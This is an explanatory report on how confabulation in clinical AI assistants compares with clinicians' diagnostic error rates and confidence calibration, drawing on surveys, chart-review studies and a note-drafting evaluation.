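# Acceptable residual error rates for medical AI, given how clinicians handle uncertainty

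## Confabulation, clinical assistants and the errors that remain

A clinical assistant is software that uses a language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT, to draft medical notes, look up evidence, support clinicians' decisions or answer patients' health questions. Its output usually reads like the work of a competent colleague, but sometimes includes a statement that nothing supports, such as a symptom the patient never mentioned or a trial that nobody ran. Most research papers call such a statement a hallucination. Some clinicians prefer confabulation, a term from the study of memory disorders.

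A clinician often reads the output before it affects a patient, and catches some of these errors. Those that remain in the decision or the record after every check are residual errors. Clinicians also make mistakes, so demanding zero residual errors would set a stricter standard than any that clinicians are held to. Hospitals, regulators and patients therefore have to decide how many residual errors they will accept.

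### A word from the memory clinic

In neurology and psychiatry, confabulation is a symptom. A man with a badly damaged memory, when asked what he did yesterday, may describe a trip to the market that never took place, and believe his own story. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, describe confabulations as false memories that fill a gap and usually fit well enough with the rest of the person's life. Doctors see them most in dementia and in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that follows severe vitamin B1 deficiency, often after years of heavy drinking. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, add stroke, brain injury and schizophrenia to the list, and note that patients who confabulate are often generally unaware of their own deficits.

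Critics object to "hallucination" mainly because it names the wrong fault. A hallucination is a perception with no outside stimulus, such as a voice in an empty room, but a language model perceives nothing. It produces text from statistical patterns in its training data, and it still produces something plausible when those patterns provide little basis for an answer. Smith and colleagues also worry that the word suggests consciousness. *Black Box Warning*, written by infectious-disease physicians, makes the more practical point that clinicians already know confabulation from their patients and will recognize the pattern. The debate continues in the journal NEJM AI, where Vannacci's *Borrowing Carefully* (2026) argues that "hallucination" wrongly places the error in perception.

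"Confabulation" has weaknesses too. Smith and colleagues concede that it is less familiar and less vivid. Some of the arguments for it are also weak. In an exchange of letters covered in AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?*, one writer agreed that "hallucination" is stigmatizing and should go, but confabulation is also a symptom of illness. De Boer and colleagues think "hallucination" is the better word for errors in one part of a clinical assistant, the speech-recognition software that turns sound into text. When a recording is silent or noisy, this software can insert words that nobody spoke, which somewhat resembles hearing voices. An assistant that writes notes from a recorded visit can therefore make errors in transcribing the visit as well as in writing the note.

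Both names refer to fluent content that the record, the cited source or the facts do not support. Three other kinds of error are easy to confuse with this error. Suppose a 70-year-old man with a penicillin allergy sees his doctor about a cough, and an assistant drafts the note and suggests a treatment.

- The note states that he smoked for forty years, and smoking never came up. This is a confabulation.
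- The note doesn't mention the penicillin allergy. This is an omission: relevant information that the assistant leaves out.
- The assistant suggests a dose that the national guideline dropped three years ago. The fact is outdated, but a real source stands behind it.
- The note correctly records a fever, a cough and a recent hotel stay, and concludes that he must have Legionnaires' disease. Every fact is true and the inference is faulty, since ordinary pneumonia would explain them just as well.

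The distinctions matter because different errors get past different checks. The doctor can catch the forty years of smoking by comparing the note with the conversation. The missing allergy leaves no sentence in the note to check. Looking up the reference won't reveal that the dose is old, because the reference exists and does recommend that dose. To catch the faulty inference, the doctor has to redo the reasoning.

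Researchers disagree about which errors count as confabulation or hallucination. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in Nature, uses "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details. In its example, a model is asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, and given identical instructions each time, but it sometimes names the correct variant of a protein and sometimes its neighbour. The definition excludes systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them. De Boer and colleagues also exclude mistakes learned from training data, and describe a model that repeats them as misinformed. Kim, Jeong and colleagues, in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), count any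 misleading medical content as hallucination, and their five categories include outdated references and incomplete chains of reasoning.

Some errors are hard to classify even with the definitions. In *Black Box Warning*, physicians asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, for a plan to treat a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection of the membranes around the brain. The plan was detailed and well organized, but it recommended starting HIV drugs immediately, which a randomized trial had shown raises the death rate in these patients. *Black Box Warning* calls this a confabulation. But prompt treatment is the right advice for most people with HIV, so one could equally say the model applied a correct rule to the wrong patient. Two careful graders could therefore classify the error differently, which would change a study's confabulation rate.

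### Four uses, and who can catch an error in each

Most American physicians now use AI in some form. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of respondents had at least one AI tool in their practice in January and early February, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's headline figure of 81% includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offers. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* that more than half of physicians use AI daily, according to a newer survey by Doximity, an online professional network for physicians that also offers them AI tools. Both surveys rely on self-reports.

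In the association's survey, 28% of physicians used AI to document visits, charts or billing codes, and 30% used it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. In principle, errors are easiest to catch in this use, because the clinician was in the room and can compare the draft with what she remembers, provided she reads it carefully the same day. A patient who sees the note later may also catch some. Errors are harder to catch in summaries of old charts, which another 28% use, because a clinician reads a summary to avoid reading the chart, and she would need the chart to find the errors.

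**Looking up evidence** has become the most common use, rising from 13% of physicians in 2024 to 39% in 2026. The best data come from OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions with references to the literature. In October 2026 the medical journal JAMA published a study of its users, which the physician-researcher Azra Bihorac summarizes in Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Between January 2024 and June 2026, 952,008 American clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians, sent the platform about 271 million questions. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. Three OpenEvidence employees co-wrote the study, which measured only use and not whether the answers were right.

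A clinician can catch an error here by opening the cited source, and OpenEvidence's sources do seem to exist. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations that it returned to 150 test questions and could not confirm that any were invented. They did not check for the more worrying failure, a real source that does not support the claim. According to the French-language summary *OpenEvidence* (2026), the editorial that JAMA published alongside the usage study warns that a reference does not guarantee that the source was read correctly or that it is relevant to the patient.

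In **decision support**, the clinician gives the assistant a particular patient's details and asks what is wrong or what to do. Only 17% of physicians in the association's survey used AI to assist with diagnosis, but looking something up is hard to distinguish from asking for a decision. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 51.9% of the OpenEvidence questions concerned clinical decisions, mainly treatment, with diagnosis at 13.9%.

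The clinician who has examined the patient and already has an opinion is best placed to catch an error. A pharmacist or colleague may catch it later, or the next blood test may reveal it. These checks depend on the checker knowing the subject well, and often she doesn't. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of the OpenEvidence questions fell outside the clinician's own field. It makes sense to ask for help with an unfamiliar subject, but wrong answers are also hardest to spot there. The meningitis plan in *Black Box Warning* would have looked fine to most doctors who don't treat the disease.

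**Answering patients directly.** A patient who asks an assistant about a new symptom at home is usually the only person who reads the answer. Kim and colleagues point out that experts are more likely than lay readers to notice a subtle medical error, so this use has the weakest check of the four. A doctor could still correct an error at the next appointment if the patient mentioned the conversation, but few patients seem to. In the association's survey, 30% of physicians believed that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most of their patients told them so, and 29% said that no patient had ever brought it up.

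### A thousand chest pain calls

A hypothetical example shows how errors pass through a check. A clinic's phone line takes 1,000 calls about chest pain. Fifty callers have an emergency, such as a heart attack, and the other 950 have something harmless, such as a strained muscle. An assistant questions each caller, writes a summary and flags the calls that look like emergencies.

Two numbers describe how well the assistant separates emergencies from harmless calls. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it correctly flags. If it flags 45 of the 50 emergencies, its sensitivity is 90%, and it misses five. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. If it clears 760 of the 950 harmless calls, its specificity is 80%, and it raises 190 false alarms. Raising one number tends to lower the other. An assistant that flagged every caller would have a sensitivity of 100%, but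 it would be useless because its specificity would be 0%.

Suppose a nurse then rings back and speaks to every caller. She recognizes three of the five missed emergencies but wrongly reassures one of the 45 callers whom the assistant had flagged correctly. She tells 140 of the 190 callers who were flagged by mistake that they don't need to go to hospital. Three people with emergencies are still at home and 50 people make a needless trip to hospital, which leaves 53 wrong decisions as the residual errors.

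To save time, the clinic might ask her to phone only the callers the assistant flagged. She would be just as good at her job, but she would never speak to the five callers it missed.

| Who checks | Emergencies missed, of 50 | Needless trips, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (assistant alone) | 5 | 190 |
| Nurse rings every caller | 3 | 50 |
| Nurse rings flagged callers only | 6 | 50 |

With the shorter list, the assistant and the nurse together have a sensitivity of 88%, compared with 90% for the assistant alone. The check removes most of the false alarms but causes one more heart attack to be missed.

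The summary in this example could contain a confabulation. Suppose one of the five missed callers went unflagged because the summary included something he never said, that the pain got worse when he pressed on his ribs, which suggests a strained muscle. A nurse who only reads the summary has no reason to doubt this, but one who asks him again will discover the error.

### Why "what rate is tolerable?" is not yet a question

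The better arrangement, in which the nurse rings everyone, misses an emergency in 0.3% of calls. That amounts to 6% of all emergencies. Counting every kind of wrong decision, it errs in 5.3% of calls. Any of these figures could correctly be called its error rate, but a vendor would presumably publish the first, and a worried patient would want the second.

Published figures differ in the same way, but by more. Lotan and colleagues found no confirmed fabrications among 4,979 citations, while *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, a test of older models on medical images, found hallucinations in 74.4% of assessments. These rates are of little use for judging which system is safer, because one study looked for fake references and the other for findings that were not in the scan. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review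 of 21 sources, did not combine their results, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently. Grading also varies. Yang and Ko, in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), reviewed 71 health care studies in which people judged a model's answers. The panels generally had five members or fewer, and many studies used scoring rules that the researchers had written themselves.

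A tool's measured error rate also depends on the questions used to test it. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, observe that researchers have tested these tools largely on hypothetical or exam-style questions, and they built their own test from 620 questions that physicians had asked in practice. Unlike exam questions, these may leave out relevant facts and have no single right answer, so an error rate measured on an exam may not carry over to the clinic.

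Even a well-defined error rate has to be compared with what would happen without the assistant. Missing three emergencies in fifty is an improvement if nurses working without it miss five, but it is worse if they miss one. For a caller who would otherwise have taken an antacid and gone to bed, the fair comparison is with no advice.

Finally, anyone reporting an error rate should say who checked the outputs, what the checkers could see and which outputs they skipped. "A clinician reviews the output" is too vague. JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence* reports that the American Medical Association adopted a policy in 2026 that AI in patient care should operate under physician oversight. A clinic could plausibly claim to meet that standard by having a doctor supervise either version of the phone line, the one that leaves three emergency patients at home or the one that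 leaves six.

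## How often clinicians are wrong, and how well they know it

Judging an assistant against clinicians requires an error rate for clinicians, and published estimates differ enormously. Hunter, Singareddy and Mundt (2024), in *Framing diagnostic error*, report between 40,000 and 4 million diagnostic errors a year in the United States, depending on the definition. They also cite an estimate of 7 million for emergency departments alone.

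A diagnosis can be called wrong because it doesn't match the truth, or because it falls short of what a clinician could reasonably have achieved with the information at hand. Suppose a student comes in with a fever and a headache, the doctor diagnoses flu, and a day later the student turns out to have meningitis. The doctor was mistaken. This was also a missed opportunity if the student already had a stiff neck and the doctor never checked for it, but not if the examination showed no warning signs. Most researchers count only missed opportunities, which is fairer to doctors but requires someone to read the chart afterwards and decide what a reasonable colleague would have noticed.

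These rates cover only diagnosis, not how often doctors put false statements into their own notes, which would be the natural comparison for an AI assistant that drafts notes.

### 347 charts from five Swiss hospitals

Much of the hospital research has looked at patients for whom something had visibly gone wrong, such as those who died or came back within days. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, studied ordinary inpatients. From the charts of 3,557 adults admitted to the internal medicine wards of five Swiss hospitals in 2022, they read in random order until they had at least 50 patients with a diagnostic error, the number they needed for their statistical analysis. That took 347 charts. The median patient was 73 years old.

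Two internists independently read each chart in chronological order, to reduce the influence of knowing the outcome. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the team had missed a chance to make the right diagnosis in time. Senior internists helped settle disagreements.

They found that 52 of the 347 patients (15%, 95% confidence interval 11.6% to 19.1%) had suffered at least one error. Of those 52, 43 were harmed, or 12.4% of all patients. Eight experienced inconvenience or dissatisfaction, and 30 had harm such as a longer stay, an invasive procedure or a move to a higher level of care. The other five, 1.4% of all patients, suffered major harm, which includes death, permanent disability and life-threatening events.

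In 40 of the 52 patients, the doctors never considered the correct diagnosis or considered it late. In 31 they ordered a necessary test late or not at all, and in 30 they did not properly follow up an important finding from the physical examination. One patient arrived with a fever, a fast pulse and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. The doctors diagnosed erysipelas, a skin infection, and gave antibiotics. When the patient deteriorated overnight, they suspected a blood clot in the lungs. Surgeons did not operate for necrotizing fasciitis, an infection that destroys the tissue under the skin, until the next morning, after the skin changes had spread and the pain had become far worse than erysipelas would explain.

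Errors were more common in complicated patients. The error rate was 20.9% in patients with three or more active conditions and 8.8% in the rest, and dementia, delirium, mental illness and active cancer were each associated with roughly double the odds of an error. An assistant that scores well on simple, single-disease cases has therefore been tested on easier cases than these doctors faced. The 15% error rate may somewhat overstate the rate for Swiss wards in general, because patients with cognitive or psychiatric disorders made up 42% of the sample but only 35% of the eligible patients.

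Marx and colleagues note that a recent American study with similar methods found a rate of only 7%. But that figure seems to cover only harmful errors, as HealthDay's *One in 14 Hospitalized Patients Face Harmful Diagnostic Errors* (2024) reports. The comparable Swiss figure would then be 12.4%, which narrows the gap by about a third.

### Agreement of 86%, and a kappa of 0.43

The two internists agreed on 299 of the 347 charts, or 86.2%. This sounds reassuring, but in 279 of those charts they agreed that nothing had gone wrong. Both saw an error in only 18, and both were unsure about two. They disagreed about the other 48, and after discussion the team counted 32 of these as errors. (The published counts don't quite add up, since 18 and 32 make 50 and the total is 52.)

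Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for luck. When errors are rare, two reviewers will agree most of the time simply because both usually answer "no error". Two people who each flagged one chart in seven at random would agree on about 76% of charts. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to 100% that the reviewers covered:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.862 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 0.43

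A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Marx and colleagues also report a Gwet's AC1 of 0.84, which statisticians usually call almost perfect. AC1 is higher than kappa here because its formula puts chance agreement much lower when nearly all charts fall into one category, at about 14% instead of 76%. The high AC1 mainly reflects how easily the reviewers recognized uneventful charts. Estimating how many errors doctors make requires agreement about the eventful charts, and the reviewers agreed poorly on those.

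The doctors' error rate would have been 5% if the study had counted only the errors that both reviewers saw independently, and almost 20% if it had counted every chart where at least one reviewer saw or suspected an error. A company whose assistant errs in 10% of cases could therefore truthfully say that it errs twice as often as doctors or about half as often, depending on which count it used.

So a claim that an AI system is "as good as doctors" means little unless the same reviewers judged both, on the same patients and by the same rule, without knowing which answers came from the AI. Even then, reviewers' mistakes make a finding of no difference more likely. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 15% of cases and the AI misdiagnoses 25%, and the reviewers catch 60% of the errors but wrongly flag 5% of correct diagnoses. They would report error rates of about 13% and 19%. The ten-point gap shrinks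 to less than six, which a small trial could easily find not statistically significant.

Some studies grade an assistant against a single doctor's opinion, so many of its "errors" will be cases where a second doctor would also have disagreed with the first. Agreeing with doctors as often as they agree with each other is a weak standard for an assistant when the kappa between doctors is only 0.43.

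Reviewers can agree more closely when the question is narrower. Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, followed 515 patients whom a Swiss emergency department sent to a medical ward. They used a fixed series of yes-or-no questions to decide whether each patient's diagnosis had changed in a way that mattered, and found that it had in 10.1% of patients. Two experts independently reviewed the 134 less obvious cases, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.68 or 0.75, depending on how finely they sorted the answers. But a diagnosis can change without anyone having made a mistake, and the ward's final diagnosis, which the study used as its standard, is sometimes wrong too.

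### Clinics, intensive care and the emergency department

The usual figure for diagnostic errors in outpatient care is 5% of American adults a year, or 12 million people (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014, *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care*). This is the share of all adults affected, including those who never see a doctor, not the chance of an error at a visit.

Singh and colleagues studied a year of primary care visits in two large health systems. Software flagged visits that were followed by an unplanned hospital stay or another unscheduled return, and reviewers read a sample of charts from flagged and ordinary visits. They found errors in 20.9% of visits followed by an unplanned hospital stay within 14 days, 5.4% of those followed by another unscheduled return, and 2.1% of ordinary visits. Applying these rates to all 212,165 visits gives about 5,126 errors, or 2.4% of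 visits and 6.3% of the 81,483 patients. Since only about 80% of American adults seek outpatient care in a given year, the share of all adults is 5.06%, or 5.08% with missed colon and lung cancers included.

The estimate is less precise than its decimals suggest. Ordinary visits account for four-fifths of the estimated errors because there were so many of them, but the reviewers found only 13 errors in the 614 ordinary visits they read. That count is compatible with a true rate of about 1.2% to 3.6%. Singh and colleagues think 5% is too low, because their software misses rare and slowly developing diseases and reviewers can see only what was written down.

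Singh and colleagues also estimate that about half of the errors could cause severe harm. Actual harm seems to be far rarer. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, a study of English general practices, cites a rate of 35.6 cases of avoidable significant harm per 100,000 patient-years in British primary care. Diagnosis was responsible for around 60% of these, or about 21 per 100,000, whereas half of Singh's 5% would be 2,500 per 100,000. Different countries and methods must explain some of this hundredfold gap, but presumably most of it exists because few of the errors that could cause harm actually do.

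The sickest hospital patients are at the other extreme. Andrew Auerbach and colleagues had reviewers read the charts of 2,428 patients who had died or moved to intensive care at 29 American academic hospitals. The reviewers found diagnostic errors in 23% of the cases and judged that an error had contributed to 6.6% of the deaths. A missed diagnosis can put a patient in intensive care, so a sample like this is bound to contain many missed diagnoses. The study does not show how often diagnostic errors happen in hospitals overall, as one of the researchers told Brigham and Women's Hospital.

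In December 2022, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality published a review by researchers at Johns Hopkins. It estimated that 5.7% of emergency department visits involve a diagnostic error, or 7.4 million errors a year, and that about 250,000 patients die as a result. Ten emergency medicine organizations publicly protested. *An Incorrect Report on Emergency Department Diagnostic Errors* (2023) gives the fullest version of their case. It appeared in ACEP Now, the magazine of the American College of Emergency Physicians, which is not a neutral source, but the article's objections are specific and mostly convincing.

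The 5.7% estimate combines two small European studies. One followed 500 patients in Tenerife more than 15 years earlier, half of whom the researchers had selected because they came back within 72 hours. Doctors there ordered CT scans for only 2% of patients, far fewer than American doctors do. The other, from Bern, compared diagnoses at admission and discharge, and its researchers wrote that they had studied "discrepancies in diagnoses, not error". The estimate of deaths depends on a single patient. As ACEP Now (2023) explains, one of 503 patients in a Canadian study died after doctors missed a tear in the wall of the aorta. Applying that 0.2% rate to all American emergency visits gives roughly a quarter of a million deaths. The conventional confidence interval runs from 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths. The Johns Hopkins team considered that implausibly wide and published a much narrower "plausible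 range" instead.

Hardeep Singh, who led the outpatient study, was among the critics. ACEP Now's *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy* (2023) quotes his comments on the draft, in which he complained of "'convenient' extrapolations and cherry picking". His own figure of 12 million is also an extrapolation, but his reviewers had looked for missed opportunities in the charts, while the two European studies mainly recorded that a diagnosis had changed. Mark Graber, who has studied diagnostic error for over 25 years and peer-reviewed the report, defended it as honest about its methods in a field with few good studies. Both can be right. The true rate may well be near 5.7%, but those two studies couldn't establish it.

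The review's figures for particular diseases come mostly from American research and are probably more useful. Doctors missed 1.5% of heart attacks and 56% of spinal abscesses. They missed 4% of strokes in patients who complained of weakness, but 40% in those who complained of dizziness.

Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, tried to get better American numbers from insurance claims. They examined 302,837 emergency hospital stays of Medicare patients with one of ten dangerous conditions and found that in 4.5% of cases, an emergency department had sent the patient home in the previous nine days. About 1.2% of comparable older people visit an emergency department and go home in any nine-day period for unrelated reasons, and subtracting this background rate leaves 3.2% after rounding. The rate was 2.1%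 for bleeding in the brain and 15.6% for spinal abscess. Nobody read the charts, so these are potential errors, and the count excludes patients who went home and died there.

| Setting | Rate | Share of what | How researchers identified errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss medical wards (Marx and colleagues) | 15% | Patients | Two reviewers read every chart |
| US outpatient care (Singh and colleagues) | 5.1% | All adults, per year | Reviewers read samples of charts |
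| The same outpatient data | 2.4% | Primary care visits | As above |
| US patients who died or moved to intensive care | 23% | Patients | Two reviewers read every chart |
| Emergency departments, US government review | 5.7% | Visits | Mostly changed diagnoses, in two European studies |
| US emergency departments (Lin and colleagues) | 3.2% | Hospital stays for ten conditions | Earlier visits in insurance claims |

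### Calibration and resolution

A wrong diagnosis does less damage when the doctor suspects it might be wrong, because she can then order a test or ask a colleague. So it matters how well clinicians' confidence tracks their accuracy. Psychologists measure this in two ways, which *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues, 2023) explains for physicians.

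Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a doctor is 80% sure of each of a hundred diagnoses, about 80 should be right. Resolution is the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones, by being more confident about the right ones. A person can have either without the other. (Researchers test language models in the same two ways.)

Two hypothetical doctors each see 100 patients and diagnose 70 correctly. Dr. Ames says she is 70% sure of every diagnosis. She is perfectly calibrated, because her confidence matches her accuracy, but she has no resolution, because she is equally confident when she is right and when she is wrong. Dr. Bell says she is 95% sure of 50 diagnoses, of which 45 are right, and 85% sure of the other 50, of which 25 are right. Her average confidence is 90% and her accuracy is 70%, so she is overconfident by 20 percentage points.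 But her resolution is good, because 25 of her 30 errors are among the diagnoses she is less sure of.

Suppose a colleague has time to review half of each doctor's patients. Dr. Ames has to choose hers at random, so the colleague will see about 15 of her 30 errors. Dr. Bell chooses the patients she is less sure about, so the colleague will see 25 of her 30. Now suppose the hospital instead tells doctors to get a second opinion whenever they are less than 80% sure. Dr. Ames sends all 100 of her patients for review, but Dr. Bell sends none, so all 30 of Dr. Bell's errors go unreviewed.

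Fraundorf and colleagues describe a debate about which ability matters more. Some researchers see overconfidence as the main problem. Others, notably Kevin Eva and Glenn Regehr, argue that doctors rarely need to know their overall accuracy and mostly need to recognize when a case calls for slowing down. The example suggests that the answer depends on what prompts a check. If time for checking is limited and doctors choose the cases, resolution determines how many errors a colleague sees. But poor calibration can prevent checks altogether if doctors seek them only when they don't feel "sure enough".

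### What happens to confidence on hard cases

*The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, describes Stuart Oskamp's classic 1965 experiment, in which psychologists, graduate students and undergraduates read the life story of a man named Kidd in several parts. After each part they answered multiple-choice questions about his personality and rated their confidence. They got 26% right after the first part, when guessing would have given 20%. Their confidence rose as they read more, but they didn't become more accurate.

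Oskamp asked only 32 people, many with no clinical training, for their impressions of somebody's character, though people often cite the experiment as a finding about medical diagnosis. Hong, Son and Kim (2026), for example, wrongly say in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* that Oskamp had clinicians diagnose a patient with the help of test results. The experiment shows that more information can make people more confident without making them more accurate. It doesn't show whether the same happens with blood tests and scans, which do narrow down a diagnosis.

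The best-known evidence on physicians comes from a 2013 experiment by Meyer and colleagues. They gave 118 physicians four written cases, some easier and some harder, according to The People's Pharmacy. The physicians got 55% of the easier cases right and 6% of the harder ones. Their average confidence was 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones.

The 6% is less alarming than it looks, because the researchers picked cases that most doctors would get wrong, and the physicians had only a page of text and couldn't go back and examine the patient. Their confidence ratings are more worrying. Accuracy fell by about nine-tenths between the easier and harder cases, but confidence fell by only about a tenth. If 6.4 out of 10 is read as 64%, the physicians were overconfident by 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. That conversion is questionable, because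 a 7 out of 10 need not mean a 70% chance, and Fraundorf and colleagues point out that only a scale of probabilities allows a true test of calibration. But on any plausible reading of the scale, confidence should have dropped by more than 0.8 points when the physicians were almost always wrong.

Other research points the same way, though less dramatically. Fraundorf and colleagues conclude that physicians' self-assessments predict their performance only weakly to moderately, and that physicians who misjudge themselves tend to be overconfident. A review of 77 studies found that clinicians' confidence was poorly calibrated regardless of their experience. In real practice, doctors do have at least some sense of which diagnoses are less reliable. Before anyone knew the outcome, the young doctors in Ackfeld's emergency department rated how difficult each diagnosis had been, and each extra point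 on the five-point scale was associated with 42% higher odds that the diagnosis would later change.

Experience may help so little because doctors seldom find out that they were wrong. A patient with the wrong diagnosis may recover anyway, go to another hospital or die, and the first doctor may hear nothing. Feedback is an obvious remedy. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 125 Dutch medical students at about the start of their hospital training. The students diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. A third got no feedback, a third learned whether each answer was right, and a third also got the correct diagnosis with an explanation. All then diagnosed ten more without feedback.

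Feedback clearly made the students better at reading X-rays. Accuracy in the final test was 49% without feedback, 65% with simple feedback and 68% with explanations. Average confidence, converted from a ten-point scale to percentages, was 57%, 64% and 64%. Students without feedback were about eight points overconfident, while the others were about right or slightly underconfident. But the gap narrowed mostly because accuracy rose, and Staal and colleagues say they can't tell whether the students had learned to judge themselves any better.

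Their main measure doesn't settle this either. They call it calibration, but it is R², which measures how closely confidence and accuracy rise and fall together, so it is closer to resolution. It rose from 0.05 without feedback to 0.12 and 0.19 with feedback, so the relationship was weak even after the best feedback. On the difficult X-rays it stayed at 0.01 or 0.02 with or without feedback. Two difficult X-rays are too few to conclude much, though doctors most need to notice their own doubt in difficult cases.

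### Tests, waiting and second opinions

Doctors rarely wait until they are certain. They order another test, watch how the illness develops, or ask someone else. All of these work better when the doctor knows she is unsure.

**Further tests.** In Meyer's experiment, physicians requested fewer additional tests when they were more confident. They asked for more reference material on harder cases. But they generally did not ask for more tests or consultations, according to *Bold and Wrong*, an article from CRICO, the malpractice insurer of Harvard's hospitals, that includes an interview with Singh. The Swiss charts fit this pattern, since a necessary test was late or missing for 31 of the 52 patients.

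Testing everyone more would not solve the problem. Lin and colleagues cite efforts to catch more spinal abscesses that increased testing without improving diagnosis. They also describe 21 community emergency departments in California where doctors treating headaches did fewer lumbar punctures and more CT scans of the blood vessels over the years, with no change in the rate of missed meningitis and brain bleeds. Tests also cause harm, from allergic reactions to operations for harmless abnormalities. For this reason, some researchers studying heart attacks and lung clots have treated a miss rate below 2% as acceptable.

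A test also helps less if the doctor misreads what the result implies. Morgan and colleagues reported in 2021 that clinicians overestimate the probability of disease. If 10 in 1,000 patients have a disease, a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% will flag nine of the ten sick patients and 99 of the 990 healthy ones. A patient with a positive result therefore has a 9 in 108 chance of being ill, or about 8%. A doctor who feels 90% sure of the diagnosis because the test is "90% accurate" is overconfident.

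**Watchful waiting** can be the right decision, and Singh and colleagues did not count it as an error when it was. Many illnesses become easier to identify within a few days, or go away. But the doctor has to keep other diagnoses in mind while waiting, and the patient needs to know which symptoms mean they should come back. One of the Swiss patients had a history of extensive blood clots and had stopped taking a blood thinner before a procedure. Three days later the patient had sharp chest pain and low oxygen, and then a fever. The doctors suspected pneumonia, but the chest X-ray showed no sign of it, and they decided to observe the patient. Later that day the patient fainted, and a CT scan found clots in both lungs. The doctors had not checked for clots, the other obvious diagnosis, even after the X-ray counted against pneumonia.

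No study described here measured how often waiting goes wrong because a doctor was too sure. This would be hard to measure, because charts seldom record whether a doctor who waited was keeping an open mind or had stopped thinking about the problem.

**Second opinions** have the most encouraging results. Ackfeld and colleagues found that the odds of a diagnosis later changing were 70% lower when a specialist took part in the emergency assessment. But the study was observational, and doctors may have called specialists for the kinds of problem that specialists can settle quickly. Ward doctors may also be reluctant to overturn a specialist's diagnosis.

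It is less certain whether doctors ask for help when they should. In laboratory studies that Fraundorf and colleagues review, people allowed to skip questions tend to skip the ones they would have got wrong, and Eva and Regehr found the same for questions outside the test-taker's knowledge. People are worse at asking for help. They sometimes don't ask even when they know they are unsure, perhaps because asking takes time and can make them look incompetent.

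A doctor who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask for help, which limits any safeguard that depends on her doubts, including an assistant she consults only when unsure. Marx and colleagues suggest that the electronic record could prompt the team to pause and reconsider the diagnosis for every patient in a high-risk group, such as those with cancer or dementia, however sure the doctors are. There are almost no trials of such measures, so it isn't known whether the prompts would catch errors or become another alert that doctors dismiss.

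## How often clinical AI assistants confabulate

Published confabulation rates for clinical assistants range from about 1.5% to more than 80%. As with doctors' errors, most of this spread comes from what the researchers counted. A rate per sentence will be far lower than a rate per scan, and questions written to trick the model tend to produce the highest rates.

### One sentence in 68

The low figure comes from note drafting. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, write notes from transcripts of mock primary care visits. They tried 18 set-ups, most of which differed in the model's instructions, and collected 25 notes from each. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, then searched the transcript for relevant facts that the note had left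 out. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support. The reviewers rated 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. Of the 191, 82 were inventions and 56 were negations, which contradict a relevant fact from the visit, as when a note records "no chest pain" for a patient who had described chest pain. Major confabulations were most common in the plan, the part of a note that colleagues act on.

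The doctors also found that the notes omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and they rated 286 of these omissions (16.7%) as major. A confabulation is more likely than an omission to be major, as Asgari and colleagues stress, but there were so many omissions that the major ones outnumbered the major confabulations by more than three to one.

An average note had 3.8 omissions and 0.4 confabulations, a ninefold difference. The headline rates, 3.45% and 1.47%, differ by a factor of only a little over two because they have different denominators. The omission rate is a share of the sentences in the transcript, which averaged 110, many of them presumably small talk. The confabulation rate is a share of the sentences in the note, which averaged 29. A company that advertises only its confabulation rate is leaving out the more common error, and it could improve that rate by making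 its notes shorter.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best set-ups make fewer errors than people do. Their benchmark is an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. One of the best set-ups did better, with three confabulations and 54 omissions in 25 notes, or 0.1 and 2.2 per note. But different reviewers graded the human notes, and the researchers picked this set-up because it had done well on these 25 notes. It had no major omissions, but zero in 25 is compatible with a true rate of up to 11% of notes. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose own product supplied the first set-ups they tested.

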